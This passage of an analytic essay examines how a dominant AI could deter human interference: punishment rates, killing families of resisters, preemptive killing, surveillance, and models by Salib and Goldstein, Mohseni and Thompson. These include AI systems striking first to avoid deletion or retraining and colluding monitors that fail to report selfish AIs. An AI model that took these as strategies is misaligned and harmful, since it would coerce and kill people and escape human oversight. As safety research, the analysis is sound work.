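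An AI that relied on punishment would have to find out who had interfered, but it would not have to catch everyone. In the earlier example, a villager stood to gain 10 by disobeying and to lose 100 if she died, and people who obeyed ran a 2 per cent risk of death. The AI could deter her by catching and killing about one offender in eight, so it would need much less surveillance than it would to stop every attempt. But if it relied on neighbours to name offenders, it would need active help after all, and some of them would accuse people out of personal grudges.

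People would also have to know what the AI had forbidden. A ban on cutting power lines is easy to follow, but a ban on building a rival AI is harder because people might use the same chips and methods to design medicines or forecast the weather. The AI could forbid all powerful computing as a precaution, but a ban that broad would catch more people who had meant no harm, and their deaths would make obedience look less safe. The AI might also see dangers in some research that it could not explain to the researchers.

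*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that threats would deter a powerful AI outside human control, because such an AI might not respond to the prospect of punishment as people do. It might therefore be able to deter people even if they had no way to deter it.

### People whom threats cannot deter

A driver who forces his way through a junction threatens a collision. He relies on the other driver to see him, to care about damage to their own car and to be in control of it. As Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle".

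Deterrence would also fail on some people. Someone whose family the AI had killed might gladly die to damage it. Others might be too ill to weigh the risk, or might be sure they would never be caught. If one person in a million could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide. Threats also do little to prevent accidents.

How much interference matters to a dominant AI depends on what the people interfering could do. Thousands of people with wire cutters would be a nuisance, but a few who could build a rival AI might be a serious danger. If they needed thousands of engineers and suppliers to build it, the AI could stop them by frightening those workers and suppliers. If a few people could build it alone, deterrence would be a poor defence.

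The AI might try to influence fanatics by threatening people they loved, much as the Germans in Greece threatened whole villages to restrain the partisans. A woman willing to die for her cause may not be willing to sacrifice her children. An AI that wanted to deter her would then have a reason to kill people who had done nothing. It would still have a reason to spare the families of people who obeyed, but the killings would be indiscriminate violence by Kalyvas's definition, because the AI would choose victims by family.

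The AI could also try to predict who was going to interfere and lock them up or kill them first. Because this would harm people for something they had not done, it could weaken the threat's effect on everyone else. Suppose offenders ran a 20 per cent risk of death. If the AI killed enough suspects to raise the risk to obedient people from 2 to 12 per cent, the threat would no longer deter the villager who stood to gain 10. The AI might avoid this problem if people understood what behaviour would make them suspects and could easily avoid it.

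### Surveillance instead of punishment

An AI that watched people closely enough could stop a saboteur at the fence, take away her wire cutters and let her go. Most people would not bother to try something they knew would fail.

Some punishment might still be useful if people who tried to interfere and failed would otherwise lose nothing. Even if the AI stopped 999 in every 1,000 attempts, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 separate attempts would succeed. A penalty would reduce the number of attempts, but the AI could impose one without killing anyone, for example by confining offenders or taking away their property.

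To stop attacks in time, the AI would need not only cameras but also machines close enough to intervene wherever someone might attack, whereas a few investigators can trace an offender afterwards. Punishment would therefore be most useful to an AI that could usually identify saboteurs but often couldn't reach them in time. Better surveillance would at first make its threats more effective, and might later make them unnecessary.

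If Soares is right that killing everyone would be easier than watching them all, an AI with no objection to killing might never build such a system. But his comparison leaves out guarding a few dangerous things, such as chip factories and large computers, which would take much less effort than watching everyone.

### Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein study whether humans and AI systems could keep the peace. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability, which might win or lose a war against humanity. Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, which gives humans a reason to strike before the AI does.

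In their model, each side either attacks, which means trying to disable or destroy the other permanently, or ignores the other:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking back raises a side's payoff from 0 to 1,000. If the other side keeps the peace, attacking raises it from 3,000 to 5,000. Both sides therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs and acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

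The model leaves out limited punishment on the grounds that it would be dangerous for either side. An AI that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, so it would do better to disable all its opponents at once. This reason does not apply to a dominant AI, which could kill a few people who interfered without fearing a war. Dominance would therefore make selective punishment safer for an AI, which strengthens the objection about interference.

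Salib and Goldstein also argue that humans could not control such AI systems just by threatening to punish them. A system that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to fear from a fine or a prison sentence. People who expected an AI to kill them anyway would likewise have nothing more to fear from its punishments.

The two sides also could not rely on an agreement not to fight, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides can profit from many small exchanges. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

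That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If later exchanges counted for less, each side would have to value every exchange at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before for the total to pass 5,000. Trust would also matter, because a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein do not expect their solution to work with an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. If the first AI systems considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." This goes too far, because an AI that can easily destroy people may have no reason to. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But he doubts that an AI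 with unlimited goals could do this, since it would want the land, energy and materials that people use.

### Why people might not believe a promise of safety

A dominant AI that wanted to deter interference would have some reason to keep its promises. At D = 100,000 in the earlier example, the AI loses 20 with deterrence and 50.1 with denial, so relying on threats leaves it 30.1 better off. It would risk losing this advantage if it killed people who had obeyed. But the advantage would disappear if denial came to require few resources or the possible damage grew too large, and people who understood this would have reason to worry that obedience would stop protecting them.

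Mohseni makes a similar point about the power to do harm. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them through what they supply to it and through the damage they could do if the two sides failed to agree. Once the AI no longer needs anything from them, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of its output they could destroy is larger than the share of all resources they need. Suppose people need 1 per cent of all resources and could destroy output worth 10. If the AI produces 500, they can threaten 2 per cent of its output, which is enough. If its output grows to 5,000, the same damage amounts to only 0.2 per cent, which is too little.

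This suggests that an AI would have less reason to bargain for people's restraint as it grew, but there are two reasons for caution. Mohseni's standard is whether people are as well off as before, and they might survive on much less. He also assumes that the harm people can do does not keep pace with the AI's growth. That seems likely for sabotage, but a rival superintelligence could threaten everything the AI had, however much it had grown.

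People's power to harm an AI can also make them less safe. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to harm AI systems, and Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Such a device might discourage an AI from attacking, but it would also give the AI a strong reason to disable the device and control the people who could rebuild it. The device would be more likely to keep the peace if the AI were confident that only an attack would set it off.

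The economist Thompson (2025) finds in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that trying to punish an AI far stronger than any government would only add to people's losses. Thompson thinks such an AI might still choose to limit its own power, as some rulers have done, for instance by capping what it takes or promising due process. People who feel secure produce more, so the AI would have more to take in the long run. An AI that wanted nothing people produced would not have this reason. But if it relied on deterrence, it might gain from a similar rule, such as a hearing before every execution, because fewer innocent people would die and obeying would be safer.

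Reassurance is easier when people are unsure what a powerful actor intends. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI. This would be difficult if they were almost certain that it would gain that advantage and use it against them. If they had serious doubts, more modest assurances might be enough to keep them from starting a war to stop the United States from gaining it. Similarly, an AI might be able to reassure people who thought it could be harmless, but people convinced that it meant to kill them would be much harder to persuade.

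Much would depend on what happened before the AI became dominant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Mohseni shows that humans may halt AI development even when continuing would benefit both sides, because an AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to the same terms later. He therefore recommends building ways to bind AI systems while people can still stop them, although these would have to work against a system that might later find a way around them.

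### Rival AIs and other audiences

An AI's treatment of people might also depend on how other AIs would respond. Thompson imagines several equally strong AIs, each able to take whatever it likes from the people in its own territory. If people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, each AI has a reason to take less. A second armed group can protect villagers in much the same way. However, none of these AIs would be dominant on its own, and the protection would last only while the AIs wanted what people produced.

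A dominant AI might be a group of systems that restrain one another. Mohseni considers a population in which some AIs leave resources to people and others keep everything. Those that keep everything have more to grow with, so they spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give up. Suppose the generous AIs leave people 5 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish ones and confiscate 20 per cent of what they have, the average penalty is 10 per cent, so the selfish ones die out.

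The penalty can fail if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, because selfish monitors do not report selfish AIs. With these numbers, it stops working once more than half of the AIs are selfish. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population, which would be hard if one group of AIs controlled everything.

The penalties in Mohseni's model apply to withholding resources from people in general, regardless of how any one person has behaved. They would protect saboteurs as much as anyone else, unless the monitors made an exception.
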